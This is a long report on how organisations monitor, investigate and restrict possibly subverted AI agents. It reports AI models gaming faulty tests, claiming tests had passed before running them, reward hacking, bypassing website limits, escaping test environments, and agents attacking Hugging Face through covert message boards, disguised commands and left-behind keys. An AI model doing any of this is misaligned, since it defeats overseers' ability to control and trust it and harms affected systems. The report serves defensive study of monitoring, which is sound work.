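A confession may be no more reliable than the accusation that prompted it. In the chess experiment, some honest agents that had received a warning saw a score of zero for each teammate and concluded that they must be the imposter. They reached this conclusion without the kind of pressure that Mahiouz's men put on their prisoners, because they assumed there had to be an imposter.

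An agent that wrongly accepts blame may also damage correct work by trying to fix it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines this problem. In its test design, the evidence that would clear the agent is in a system the agent cannot access. The agent should leave its work alone and ask for that evidence. If it changes the work instead, a replay of later events shows what the change broke. An adversary could therefore use a false accusation to make an innocent agent damage its own work, so an organisation should save a copy of the work before telling the agent about the accusation.

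## Keeping agents and staff cooperative under monitoring

Suspicion can reduce cooperation within an organisation in three ways. Agents may stop helping each other, staff may stop confiding in the monitoring team, and an agent may behave differently towards its overseers once it knows they are watching. Several experiments directly measure the loss of cooperation between agents. The evidence on staff comes mostly from laboratory games and small surveys. Very few experiments have tested how agents respond to being watched.

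### What warier agents refuse

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné-Lefebvre et al., 2025) simulated a laboratory run by seven AI agents. An attacker controlled one agent and used it to send hostile instructions to the others, which sometimes obeyed them and passed them on. The researchers tried four defences. Two were general safety warnings in the agents' instructions. The other two, called vaccines, gave each agent a false memory of safely handling a hostile instruction.

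Without a defence, the team scored 76.7% for robustness, the study's measure of resistance to the attack. The defences raised the score to between 83% and 90%, so even the best one closed only a little over half of the gap to 100%.

To measure how the defences affected cooperation, the researchers also sent the agents odd but harmless requests. Undefended agents accepted 87.1% of them. The two warnings reduced acceptance to 52.3% and 60.7%, so the agents refused at least three times as many harmless requests. The vaccines left acceptance unchanged. The "security tax" in the paper's title therefore came from the warnings, and an organisation may be able to avoid much of it. A remembered example may show an agent what a hostile request looks like, whereas a general warning gives it a reason to distrust anything unusual. But a vaccine might do little against an attack that doesn't resemble the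 memory.

Accepting odd requests is only a rough stand-in for useful collaboration, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge, because most requests at work are ordinary. If 2% of the requests in a fleet look odd, the costlier warning would make agents refuse this many more of all requests:

0.02 × (0.871 − 0.523) ≈ 0.7%

That is a small loss for a single request. But a task with 20 handoffs would have about a 13% chance of meeting at least one of these extra refusals, so long chains of agents would be affected most.

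*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* compared 13 ways of organising a team of agents on browser, desktop and coding tasks. The arrangement greatly affected how easily someone could misuse the team, but the safest arrangement in one environment was the riskiest in another. Security did not correlate with performance, so an organisation whose agents have become slower and more cautious can't assume that they have become safer. It needs to measure both security and performance.

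### Telling a team to name the culprit

Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, tested what happens when agents are told to find someone to blame. Four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini made soup together in a version of the video game Overcooked, messaging each other as they worked. In some games, one of them had secret instructions to promise one thing and do another, take over its teammates' jobs, or leave ingredients in inconvenient places. The researchers asked every team to point out bottlenecks, and told half the teams to also identify the agent causing the trouble and confront it directly. The table gives the average number of soups a team finished in three minutes.

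| Disruptive member | Point out bottlenecks | Also name the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Breaks promises | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Takes over others' jobs | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Misplaces ingredients | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Naming the culprit helped most against the agent that misplaced ingredients, which did the most damage. But it cost teams with no disruptive member 37.5% of their output. Their agents blamed each other for ordinary hitches, and each accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused. On these averages, the instruction is worth giving only if the chance that a team contains an agent that misplaces ingredients is above

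3.0 / (3.0 + 2.1) ≈ 59%

The equivalent figures in the chess experiment by Le Mercier and colleagues were 26% and 45%. Both experiments suggest that an organisation should not put a whole fleet on alert without a particular reason to suspect a team.

It is hard to explain why, among teams told to name the culprit, those with no disruptive member made fewer soups than those with a promise-breaker or a job-stealer. Interruptions alone cannot explain this, because agents also accused each other in the teams with a disruptive member. The size of the loss is therefore less certain than its direction, which agrees with the chess results.

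Teammates usually identified the right agent. In 97% of games they singled out the one that misplaced ingredients, but in only 31% did anyone send a message that both named it and described what had gone wrong. Often they just repeated the same order. When the agent instead broke its promises, such messages appeared in 61% of games, and teams recovered better. A broken promise is also easier to spot and does less harm, so the messages may not have caused the better recovery. In nearly half of the messages responding to the promise-breaker, the sender simply took over the neglected job. This kept the team producing soup, but an organisation that judged its agents' vigilance by their accusations would miss it.

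### How much agents check each other's work

Some checking is necessary even when every agent means well. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026) describes honest colleagues that answer a different question from the one asked, leave out a crucial detail or fail to reply in time. The agent that made the request then has to notice the gap and follow up.

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured how much AI agents check each other when checking costs them something. In a survival game, each of four agents held one part of a password. An agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's part, or it could volunteer the whole password. A correct password freed the team, and a wrong one killed the volunteer. If nobody volunteered, the game eliminated an agent at random. Chen compared models that remembered earlier games with copies that did not.

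When one teammate was always right, the four more capable models learned to check roughly 60% to 85% less. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash only went from 6.2 checks per game to 5.7. In games where the teammate sometimes failed, 44% of the Flash agents survived, compared with 74% to 84% for the other models, and 99% of the Flash deaths happened because nobody volunteered. The game penalizes delay severely, and Flash was one of the two smaller models, so constant checking may do less harm elsewhere. But indecision also does harm when an agent is repairing a failing system or working to a deadline.

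Models differed in whom they suspected after a mistake. When one teammate failed in the first game, GPT-5.1 later aimed almost half of its checks at that teammate. Claude Opus 4.6 aimed only about a quarter of its checks at that teammate and the rest at teammates that had never been wrong. Two failures in a row made both Claude models more suspicious than two failures several games apart. A short outage could therefore leave agents re-checking each other long after engineers had fixed the fault. Chen suggests logging which agents verify which others so that operators can see this.

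The unreliable teammate in this game followed a script and had no plan to deceive. A subverted agent could behave well until its teammates stopped checking, then exploit their trust. Random checks by a separate system would reduce that risk without requiring every agent to stay suspicious of all the others.

### When agents cooperate too well

Cooperation can harm the organisation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared discoveries and helped each other effectively. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) defines its field partly by threats that arise or grow through agents' interactions, so testing each agent alone will not reveal them. Dividing up work can create such a threat, since earlier research cited in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* found that splitting a task into pieces lets harmful requests slip past agents.

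It therefore helps to specify what agents should trust each other with. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes how readily an agent accepts another's claims, what information and actions it allows the other, and how quickly it can withdraw that permission. An organisation can set these separately. For example, it may want a testing agent to take a coding agent's bug report seriously but never to hand over a password just because the coding agent says it has approval. The organisation loses no useful cooperation when the testing agent refuses.

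### Whether control makes people less helpful

The best-known experiment on resentment of control is a game played for money in Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One player received 120 points and decided how many to give to a second player, who received two points for each one given. Before that decision, the second player could impose a minimum or leave the choice free. When the available minimum was 10 points, people gave 17.5 on average if it was imposed and 23.0 if it was not. Second players who imposed it therefore received an average of 35 points instead of 46.

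Most people gave less when they were required to give a minimum amount, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw the requirement as a sign of distrust. But tighter control did not always do more harm. A minimum of 20 forced the least generous players to give more, which made up for the lost goodwill.

The size of the effect is in doubt. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the versions with low and medium minimums three times, with 364 participants from different groups of students. Their results largely conflicted with the original findings, and the hidden costs they found were mostly small. Other experiments have reproduced the effect, and it disappeared when the minimum applied to both players. That is a reason to apply monitoring rules to managers and the monitoring team as well as everyone else.

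These games are also only indirect evidence about monitoring, because they impose a minimum, which restricts what someone can do, while monitoring records what they did. An employee may resent either, but only a restriction prevents the behaviour when nobody checks the records.

Moore, Perl and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University apply a similar idea to insider threats in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016). They argue for positive incentives, which encourage employees to act in the organisation's interests instead of forcing them to. Moore warns in *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction* that relying too heavily on force can make insider threats worse. He writes that an organisation can strengthen employees' engagement with their jobs, their sense that the organisation supports them, and their connections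 with colleagues.

The evidence for this is thin. Moore's model draws on three insider incidents and an exploratory survey. In the survey results that Carnegie Mellon University presented in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat* (2017), organisations that gave employees more support had less computer misuse by insiders. But the results covered only 23 of about 90 organisations, and those with little misuse may have found it easier to be supportive. The survey also did not test whether reducing surveillance would reduce misuse. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* recommends only that support complement rules, monitoring and technical limits, not replace them.

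### Whether the risk of detection deters people

Goodwill alone did not restrain Hanssen, but he told investigators that a serious risk of detection would have done so. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the FBI should stop relying on trust and base its security on deterrence and detection.

A spy's account of what would have stopped him is weak evidence, since it shifts some of the blame to his employer. His actions are more informative. Hanssen broke off contact with the KGB in December 1991, just as the FBI and CIA were starting a new mole hunt that he knew about. He said he stopped out of guilt. The Inspector General's office doubted this, but the mole hunt was not the only new risk, since the collapse of the Soviet Union that month had also made exposure more likely. But in 1993, while the hunt was still under way, he recklessly approached a Russian officer. The risk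 of detection may have restrained him only some of the time.

Monitoring can deter spies without losing employees' goodwill, because employees may react differently to different kinds of checking. Financial disclosure, the check Hanssen feared most, does not single anyone out if everyone with the same access has to do it. Routine audits of computer searches have the same advantage. Secret inquiries like Angleton's, based on someone's surname or old posting, give loyal people much more reason for resentment, and a real spy learns little from them about what he is likely to be caught doing.

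An organisation that runs AI agents can tell its staff what the monitor records, apply the same rules to everyone with similar access, and explain each stopped run. An employee who knows that a run was stopped because the agent tried to open a payroll file can correct the task. Without an explanation, the employee may try again with a tool that nobody monitors.

### What changes when an agent is told it is watched

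There is no good evidence that current AI models resent monitoring, so research on the hidden costs of control in people is a poor basis for predicting how agents will react. Mentioning monitoring in a model's instructions can still affect what it does, as anything else in them can. It might make the model more careful, remind it of a rule, or lead it to expect a test.

The most direct experiment is in Ghosh's *Truthgate* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted 60 programming tasks in which one test had the wrong answer, so no honest solution could pass. The model cheated on 22 of them by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned its wrong answer. Ghosh then added one sentence to the instructions and ran the same tasks again.

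| Added sentence | Tasks with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| An AI reviewer will check the full transcript for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work and test results | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases to pass the tests | 1 |

Honest work did not noticeably suffer. On 30 versions of the tasks with correct tests, the model passed 28 or 29 whichever sentence it received. This result rules out only a large loss. In the soup experiment, by contrast, telling agents to find a culprit cut the output of honest teams by more than a third. A notice about an agent's own conduct gives it no reason to interrupt its teammates.

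The most effective sentence did not mention an observer. This suggests that the notices worked at least partly by making clear that special cases were unacceptable, and not through anything like fear of being caught. An organisation that wants its agents to follow a rule should therefore state the rule as well as announce the monitoring.

Ghosh also tested whether monitoring would lead the model to cheat where it thought nobody was watching. In another set of runs, Ghosh told the model that its session was recorded but, falsely, that nobody would record or review its use of a private tool. The model cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 without the tool, and none of the four cheats used it. The experiment was large enough to rule out a return to the original level of cheating, but it had only a 41% chance of detecting a shift half that size.

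Ghosh examined 55 cases of cheating by three Claude models, nine of them from runs with the notice about an AI reviewer. The models described the special case every time they were asked for a final report, but Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 volunteered it in none of 52 cases. The request invited disclosure by asking for anything the user should know, and these models had not been trying to hide a larger plan. A subverted agent might well lie. Even so, asking every agent for a final report takes very little effort, and it would reveal shortcuts taken by many honest agents.

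In a larger study, a notice telling models that their reasoning was being monitored made little difference to their candour. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions containing hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models mentioned the hints in 20.7% of their explanations without the notice and 21.8% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. In a follow-up with fewer models, the strongest combination of warnings raised the rate from 33.2% to 39.5%. The simple notice did not hurt accuracy, which was 43.6% without it and 44.1% with it.

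Mehta also ordered models to look for hints and report them. By the study's automatic count, they then reported hints in 68.2% of questions that contained none. That figure is probably too high, because the count relied on words such as "hint" and "notice" and could have treated "I notice no hints" as a report of one. Accuracy also fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, a result that does not depend on this count, though Mehta did not match the questions across conditions. Models under this order chose the wrong answer suggested by the hint 53.2% of the time, compared with 29.5% without the order. Asking an agent to search its material for suspicious influences may therefore draw its attention to them and make it more likely to follow them.

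Monitoring can also change an agent's style without changing its conduct. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) found that models used a more varied vocabulary when told they were being monitored. The effect was slightly larger for a human observer than for an AI one, but the difference was under three percentage points, well within the normal variation between runs. A more varied vocabulary also does not show that an agent is working better or being more honest.

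This evidence is thin because Ghosh tested the notices on only one model and one kind of cheating, and none of these experiments involved an agent with hostile instructions or a hidden goal. The results support using short notices to discourage shortcuts, but not relying on them to restrain a subverted agent. The notices could make investigations harder if they help a subverted agent recognise when someone is testing it.

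### Measures to track

An organisation can watch for lost cooperation with four measures, each of which could also change for an innocent reason.

| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Agents finish less work after a change in monitoring | The tasks became harder |
| Refused handoffs | Agents turn down harmless requests from teammates | The requests exceeded the sender's permissions |
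| Work outside monitored systems | Code or payments appear with no matching agent record | The logging failed |
| Voluntary reports of mistakes | Staff or agents report a smaller share of known mistakes | Reviewers have become better at finding mistakes first |

The best way to rule out harder tasks as the cause of a drop in completion is to introduce the new monitoring for a random half of the teams and compare the two halves. Small losses take many tasks to detect. An 80% chance of noticing a fall in completion from 90% to 88% requires about 3,800 tasks in each half. A large fleet could complete that many in a day, but a small one might need months.

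Refused handoffs are easier to test because the organisation can send the requests itself. It should mix odd but harmless requests with simulated attacks and record how often agents accept each. If a warning lowers acceptance of both equally, it has made the agents less helpful without making them better at recognising an attack. About 25 harmless requests with the warning and 25 without it would usually be enough to detect a fall as large as the one Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found, from 87% to 52%.

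Staff who have moved their work to unmonitored tools may not admit it in a survey. The organisation can instead compare its spending on AI services, and the code its staff submit, with the fleet's records. A rise in spending or code that those records don't account for, soon after a run of false alerts, would suggest that staff are avoiding the monitor. The organisation should ask them what went wrong before treating them as suspects, or it will give them another reason to hide what they do.

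The number of mistakes staff report means little on its own. Suppose staff report 40 mistakes in a month and reviewers find another 10, so staff reported 80% of the known total. If reports then fall to 20 and reviewers find another 5, the rate is still 80% and the work has probably improved. If reviewers instead find another 30, the rate has dropped to 40%, and staff may have become afraid to speak up.

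The organisation should count what agents volunteer separately from what they admit when asked, because Ghosh found a wide gap between the two. It should also use an agent's last report rather than its first. In 5 of 40 runs in another of Ghosh's experiments, Sonnet 5.5 reported that its code had passed tests it had not yet run, and it corrected all five reports before it finished.

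## Choosing what to do to a suspected agent

Investigations often end without a definite answer, which leaves an organisation with an agent that is probably innocent but might be subverted. The table lists the organisation's possible responses, from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Cost if the suspicion is false | What stays exposed if it is true | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read its records more closely | Computing and reviewers' time | Everything, until someone acts | Nothing to undo |
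| Repeat the task with a fresh copy | Doing the task twice | The first agent's access, and any fault both copies share | Nothing to undo |
| Narrow its access | Some tasks slow down or fail | Whatever it can still reach | Yes, quickly |
| Pause it | Delay for everyone waiting | Other agents with the same fault, and anything it left behind | Yes, if someone saves its state |
| Discard its work | Redoing the task and whatever others built on it | Data it has already sent out | Only if someone keeps a copy |
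| Suspend a capability across the fleet | Every task that needs it stops | Harm that does not depend on it | Yes, but not the lost time |
| Withdraw a model version | Every agent running on it stops | Causes outside the model, such as a shared file | Yes, if someone keeps the weights |

Even monitoring, the mildest response, requires extra computing. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach, adds new safeguards* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers, though the figure varies widely. If a first check that used little computing limited monitoring to 1% of runs, the extra computing would fall to about 0.2%.

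### How strong the evidence has to be

By the decision rule for setting a monitor's threshold, a step is worth taking when the odds of subversion exceed the cost of a mistaken step divided by the harm it would prevent. Suppose a pause costs $500 and would prevent a $10 million loss:

500 / 10,000,000 = 0.005%

Withdrawing a model version might cost $50 million and prevent a fleet-wide loss of $1 billion. Withdrawal is then worthwhile if the odds that the version is subverted are better than 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. The table adds some other invented costs.

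| Step | Cost if mistaken | Loss it would prevent | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer reading | $20 | $1 million | 0.002% |
| Narrower access | $200 | $5 million | 0.004% |
| Pause | $500 | $10 million | 0.005% |
| Discarding work | $20,000 | $1 million | 2% |
| Suspending a capability | $3 million | $100 million | 3% |
| Withdrawing a model version | $50 million | $1 billion | 5% |

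In the fleet of 100,000 runs, an alert had about a 0.8% chance of being true. That is more than enough to justify pausing the agent, but not discarding its work. Weak evidence can justify a mild step because the step does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, and it gives investigators time to find stronger evidence.

The third column lists only the loss that each step would prevent beyond the steps already taken. The figure for discarding work assumes that the organisation has already paused the agent, so the only remaining danger is a fault in the work it has produced. If the organisation used the full $10 million instead, discarding the work would seem worthwhile at 0.2%, and the organisation would throw away a lot of good work to prevent harm that the pause had already prevented.

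An agent that could cause a $10 million loss should wait until the monitor has read its record, because the probability of subversion that justifies a pause is below the fleet's base rate of 0.01%. If the monitor raises no alert, the chance that the run is subverted is about 0.002%, and the organisation can let it continue.

The last two rows depend on the probability that a common cause has subverted much of the fleet. A single alert provides almost no evidence of this, but a thorough examination of a randomly chosen agent can. With a prior of 0.01%, finding that such an agent is subverted raises the probability to about 5%, almost exactly the threshold for withdrawing the model.

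The organisation should examine a second agent before it spends $50 million. If that agent is also subverted, the chance of a common cause rises to about 96%. If it is innocent, the chance falls to about 2.4%. The organisation can pause the whole fleet during the examination. If an hour's pause costs $200,000 and would prevent the $1 billion loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of that loss is above 0.02%.

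### Restricting people under suspicion

When the FBI identified Robert Hanssen as a Russian spy in late 2000, it kept him at work instead of suspending him. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, it offered him a senior post at headquarters, where it could watch him closely, and arrested him in February 2001 after a three-month investigation. This gave the FBI time to gather evidence without alarming him, though he might have stolen more secrets in the meantime. Kelley, who was innocent, had by then been suspended from the CIA for well over a year.

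An organisation does not need to prove a case against an AI agent in court, so it has less reason to keep a strongly suspected one working. The main reason would be to find out who controls it or which other agents are involved. Investigators can often do that with a copy that has access only to false data, although the copy may notice that the data is false.

Earlier attempts to limit Hanssen had failed because they did not change what he could read. In the late 1980s, after he disclosed sensitive information to a Soviet defector, colleagues tried informally to restrict his access. A supervisor heard about the breach, but nobody documented it or took formal action. In 1995 the FBI moved him to a liaison job at the State Department because he had proved a poor manager. His superiors considered the job out of the mainstream, but they gave him a computer connected to the FBI's case files, and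 he used it to look up espionage investigations. Moving a suspected AI agent to a less important task would also fail if the agent kept its old passwords.

The FBI has also kept a large group of employees under extra scrutiny for years. It created the Post-Adjudication Risk Management programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The programme was originally meant to stop foreign spies from recruiting newly hired linguists (International Business Times, *FBI internal surveillance program rankles employees*). By 2015 it covered about 1,000 people, including agents with ties abroad, according to Government Executive's *FBI employees say surveillance program hinders careers* (2015). The list had more than doubled since it began, according to a book excerpt from the University of Nebraska Press (*Excerpt*, 2017).

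Employees on the list faced more frequent polygraph tests and security interviews, as well as reviews of their travel, electronic communications and file downloads. Some said this limited their assignments and held back their careers. Nawaguna reports for Reuters that some felt forced to cut off contact with relatives abroad. In Reuters' *FBI workers with foreign ties face unfair security checks*, the FBI responds that it protects secret information while taking into account any effect on the employee.

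These press accounts all draw on one New York Times report and mostly give the employees' side, so we can't tell from them how many careers suffered. Still, the complaints are plausible. Foreign ties may make someone easier to coerce, which could justify some extra checks, but they are weak evidence about any particular person. The FBI had also hired some of these employees for the languages and cultural knowledge that came with those ties.

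An organisation should estimate the harm a restriction will do over the whole time it is likely to last, because one extra interview is a mild response to weak evidence but becomes a severe one if it leads to years of interviews and lost assignments. Permanent extra checks on every agent that reads outside email might do little harm, but the employees who run those agents could reasonably object if they themselves remained subject to the checks each time they changed jobs.

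### Suspending a capability

An organisation can take a capability away from all its agents without working out which are subverted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude, acting on real websites, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

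Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact but still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Southern (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that some of the actions happened during internal use, which the suspension did not cover.

The suspension was easy to reverse, and it prevented further incidents of this kind in evaluations while Anthropic investigated. It was a reasonable response even to minor harm, because Claude had repeated the behaviour in several forms and the next case might have been worse. The main drawback is that evaluations without live access cannot show how Claude behaves on live websites, and Anthropic had discovered some of these problems by observing that behaviour.

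Anthropic had also suspended work in the summer, after Claude broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped the riskier parts of training for several weeks. The suspension gave Anthropic time to build a narrower control that could replace most of it: a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. By the end of August, the tests and most of the training had resumed.

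### What a reset leaves behind

Resetting an agent means ending its run and starting a fresh copy. This is quick, takes few resources, and removes any hostile text the agent picked up during the run. But it can also erase the files, memory and running programs that would show investigators what happened.

A saved transcript may not make up for that loss, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the July attack had developed a way to run one command while appearing to run another. Before a reset, an organisation should therefore cut off the agent's network access, then copy the state of its computer and the network logs to storage that no agent can reach. It should also record the model version and settings, which investigators will need to replay the run.

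OpenAI kept some of this evidence on 5 July, when it took down Artifactory, the software service that hosted the agents' first message board. It preserved the service's storage, revoked the agents' login details and removed a password that many runs had shared. It then blocked the routes that agents had used to gain control. These were sensible security repairs, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, and cleared it only as a side effect of rebuilding the service.

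On 8 July, agents set up another board and wrote their messages in folder names instead of in files. The research model behind most of the activity had been in training while the earlier board and an unintended route to the internet were available, so it may have formed a habit of looking for such channels and kept it in the rebuilt service.

Agents can also leave tools for others to use after their own runs end. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found a key and some code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory. They used these to create new administrator credentials. Ending every run of the original model would not have prevented this, because the key still worked.

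In February 2026, Anthropic combined a reset with a repair after noticing that Mythos Preview, a model in training, had begun reward hacking, which means finding ways to earn rewards without doing the task properly. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the exercises that had taught the behaviour. With a reset alone, the model might have learned the same habits again.

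Even this did not solve the wider problem, because Anthropic was producing training exercises faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, flagged over 10% as faulty and reinstated those only after fixing them. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to its later incidents. It now asks outside testers to confirm that each cybersecurity challenge can be solved, which addresses a cause that OpenAI had not fixed when it restarted its tests in July.

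### What OpenAI changed after the attack

After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI stopped the tests and cut off outgoing network access for the affected research systems. It also disabled 311 Artifactory storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work using the research model's family and locked away the weights. It had missed one version, which it found and shut down on 29 July. To withdraw a model quickly, an organisation needs an up-to-date list of every version and where each one runs.

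OpenAI kept the model's weights in restricted storage, so investigators could still test it. Only a few employees used the model, so withdrawing it was much less disruptive than withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol, which remained available to customers, would have been.

The effects on OpenAI's other work were larger. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* acknowledges that strict new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". For two weeks, the company also stopped reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which models learn from rewards) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the largest planned run stayed on hold after that pause. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that in October the company resumed training and internal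 use of its most advanced models, after barring internet access during frontier training.

Before resuming training, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* groups the weaknesses the models found into escapes from virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. Agents had exploited the same kinds of weakness in July.

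OpenAI also now expects on-call staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts about it is false. On 27 June, staff had traced an alert to real misconduct and still advised that the tests could continue. A rule like the new one would have required them to stop the tests.

The new rule should rarely interrupt ordinary coding work, where OpenAI's monitor raised no highest-severity alerts in five months. Interruptions may be more common now that monitoring also covers training and tests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November monitoring covered all internal uses in which models have tools.

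Acting within thirty minutes would have been soon enough to limit the July attack, in which agents took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers, but it could be too slow for an agent that already has a valuable file and a way to send it out. For such cases, OpenAI has added an automatic stop if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that staff can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. OpenAI is also working on ending tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

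Another planned tool would let staff stop agents by type or by task across the whole company, which could make suspensions much cheaper. In the invented example, withdrawing a model version cost $50 million. If the danger came only from cybersecurity tests, and stopping those cost $5 million, the threshold would fall from about 5% to 0.5%.

OpenAI is also writing rules on who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper treats a full safety case, a structured argument like those used in aviation, as an aspiration.

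Most of what is known about these changes comes from OpenAI, and the investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover its plans for preventing another incident. The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved them with hindsight, so they may do less well against an unfamiliar attack.

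### Closing a case

Every restriction should have a deadline, because a cheap step becomes expensive if nobody ends it. Suppose $500 covers the first four hours of a pause and each further hour costs $125. If there is a 0.8% chance that the agent is subverted and $10 million is at stake, the pause is worth at most about $80,000, and it would cost that much after about 27 days. By comparison, FBI employees waited an average of 357 days for a decision after a worrying polygraph result.

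When the deadline arrives, investigators should have to produce new evidence or lift the restriction. If release were purely automatic, an attacker could wait for it. With AI agents, the organisation can often avoid this problem by keeping the suspect frozen, which requires little more than storage, and giving its task to a fresh copy. This works only if the suspicion is confined to one agent. If the model itself is in doubt, the replacement has to run on a different model.

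If the alert was clearly false, the agent should get back all its access, with new passwords in case the old ones leaked. Otherwise, innocent agents will gradually lose the ability to do their jobs. If 22% of long-running agents get a false alert each year, as in the earlier example, and each alert permanently removes a permission, more than half will have lost at least one permission within three years.

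If an investigation ends without a clear answer, work may need to resume gradually. OpenAI approved research work piece by piece after the attack, and Anthropic kept some risky training exercises paused until people could review them. In each case, the work that resumed first could help show whether the new controls were effective.

The organisation also has to correct every record that repeated the suspicion, including reputation scores, messages to other agents and the number of alerts against the employee's account. It should tell the employee the result. Being cleared did not restore Richard Kovich's career at the CIA, and some officers received compensation only after Congress passed a law allowing it.

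Anyone correcting a record should add the outcome and the reason for it but keep the original evidence, because a closed case may need reopening. Anthropic found the fourth case of Claude breaking into a real system seven months after it happened, and then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, which it could do only because it had kept them.

An organisation may also need to correct how it has classified a case. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the attack primarily as a security problem and later recognised that its models' misaligned strategies had driven it. In such a case, the organisation has to fix the security flaw and also change the training that made its agents willing to exploit it.

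Finally, the organisation should use confirmed false positives to improve the monitor. Reviewers can add them to the examples used to set its threshold, or write an exception for a harmless pattern. But they have to be sure the alerts were false. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training exercises as false positives, so faulty exercises stayed in use for longer. If the organisation adjusts the monitor using mistakes like these, the monitor will miss the same problem next time. A second reviewer should therefore check any case used to change the monitor.

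The organisation should also test the changed monitor on known attacks before relying on it. Suppose an exception prevents 200 false alerts a day, each of which would have led to a $500 pause. The exception saves $100,000 a day, but one additional missed attack every 100 days, costing $10 million, would cancel the saving.
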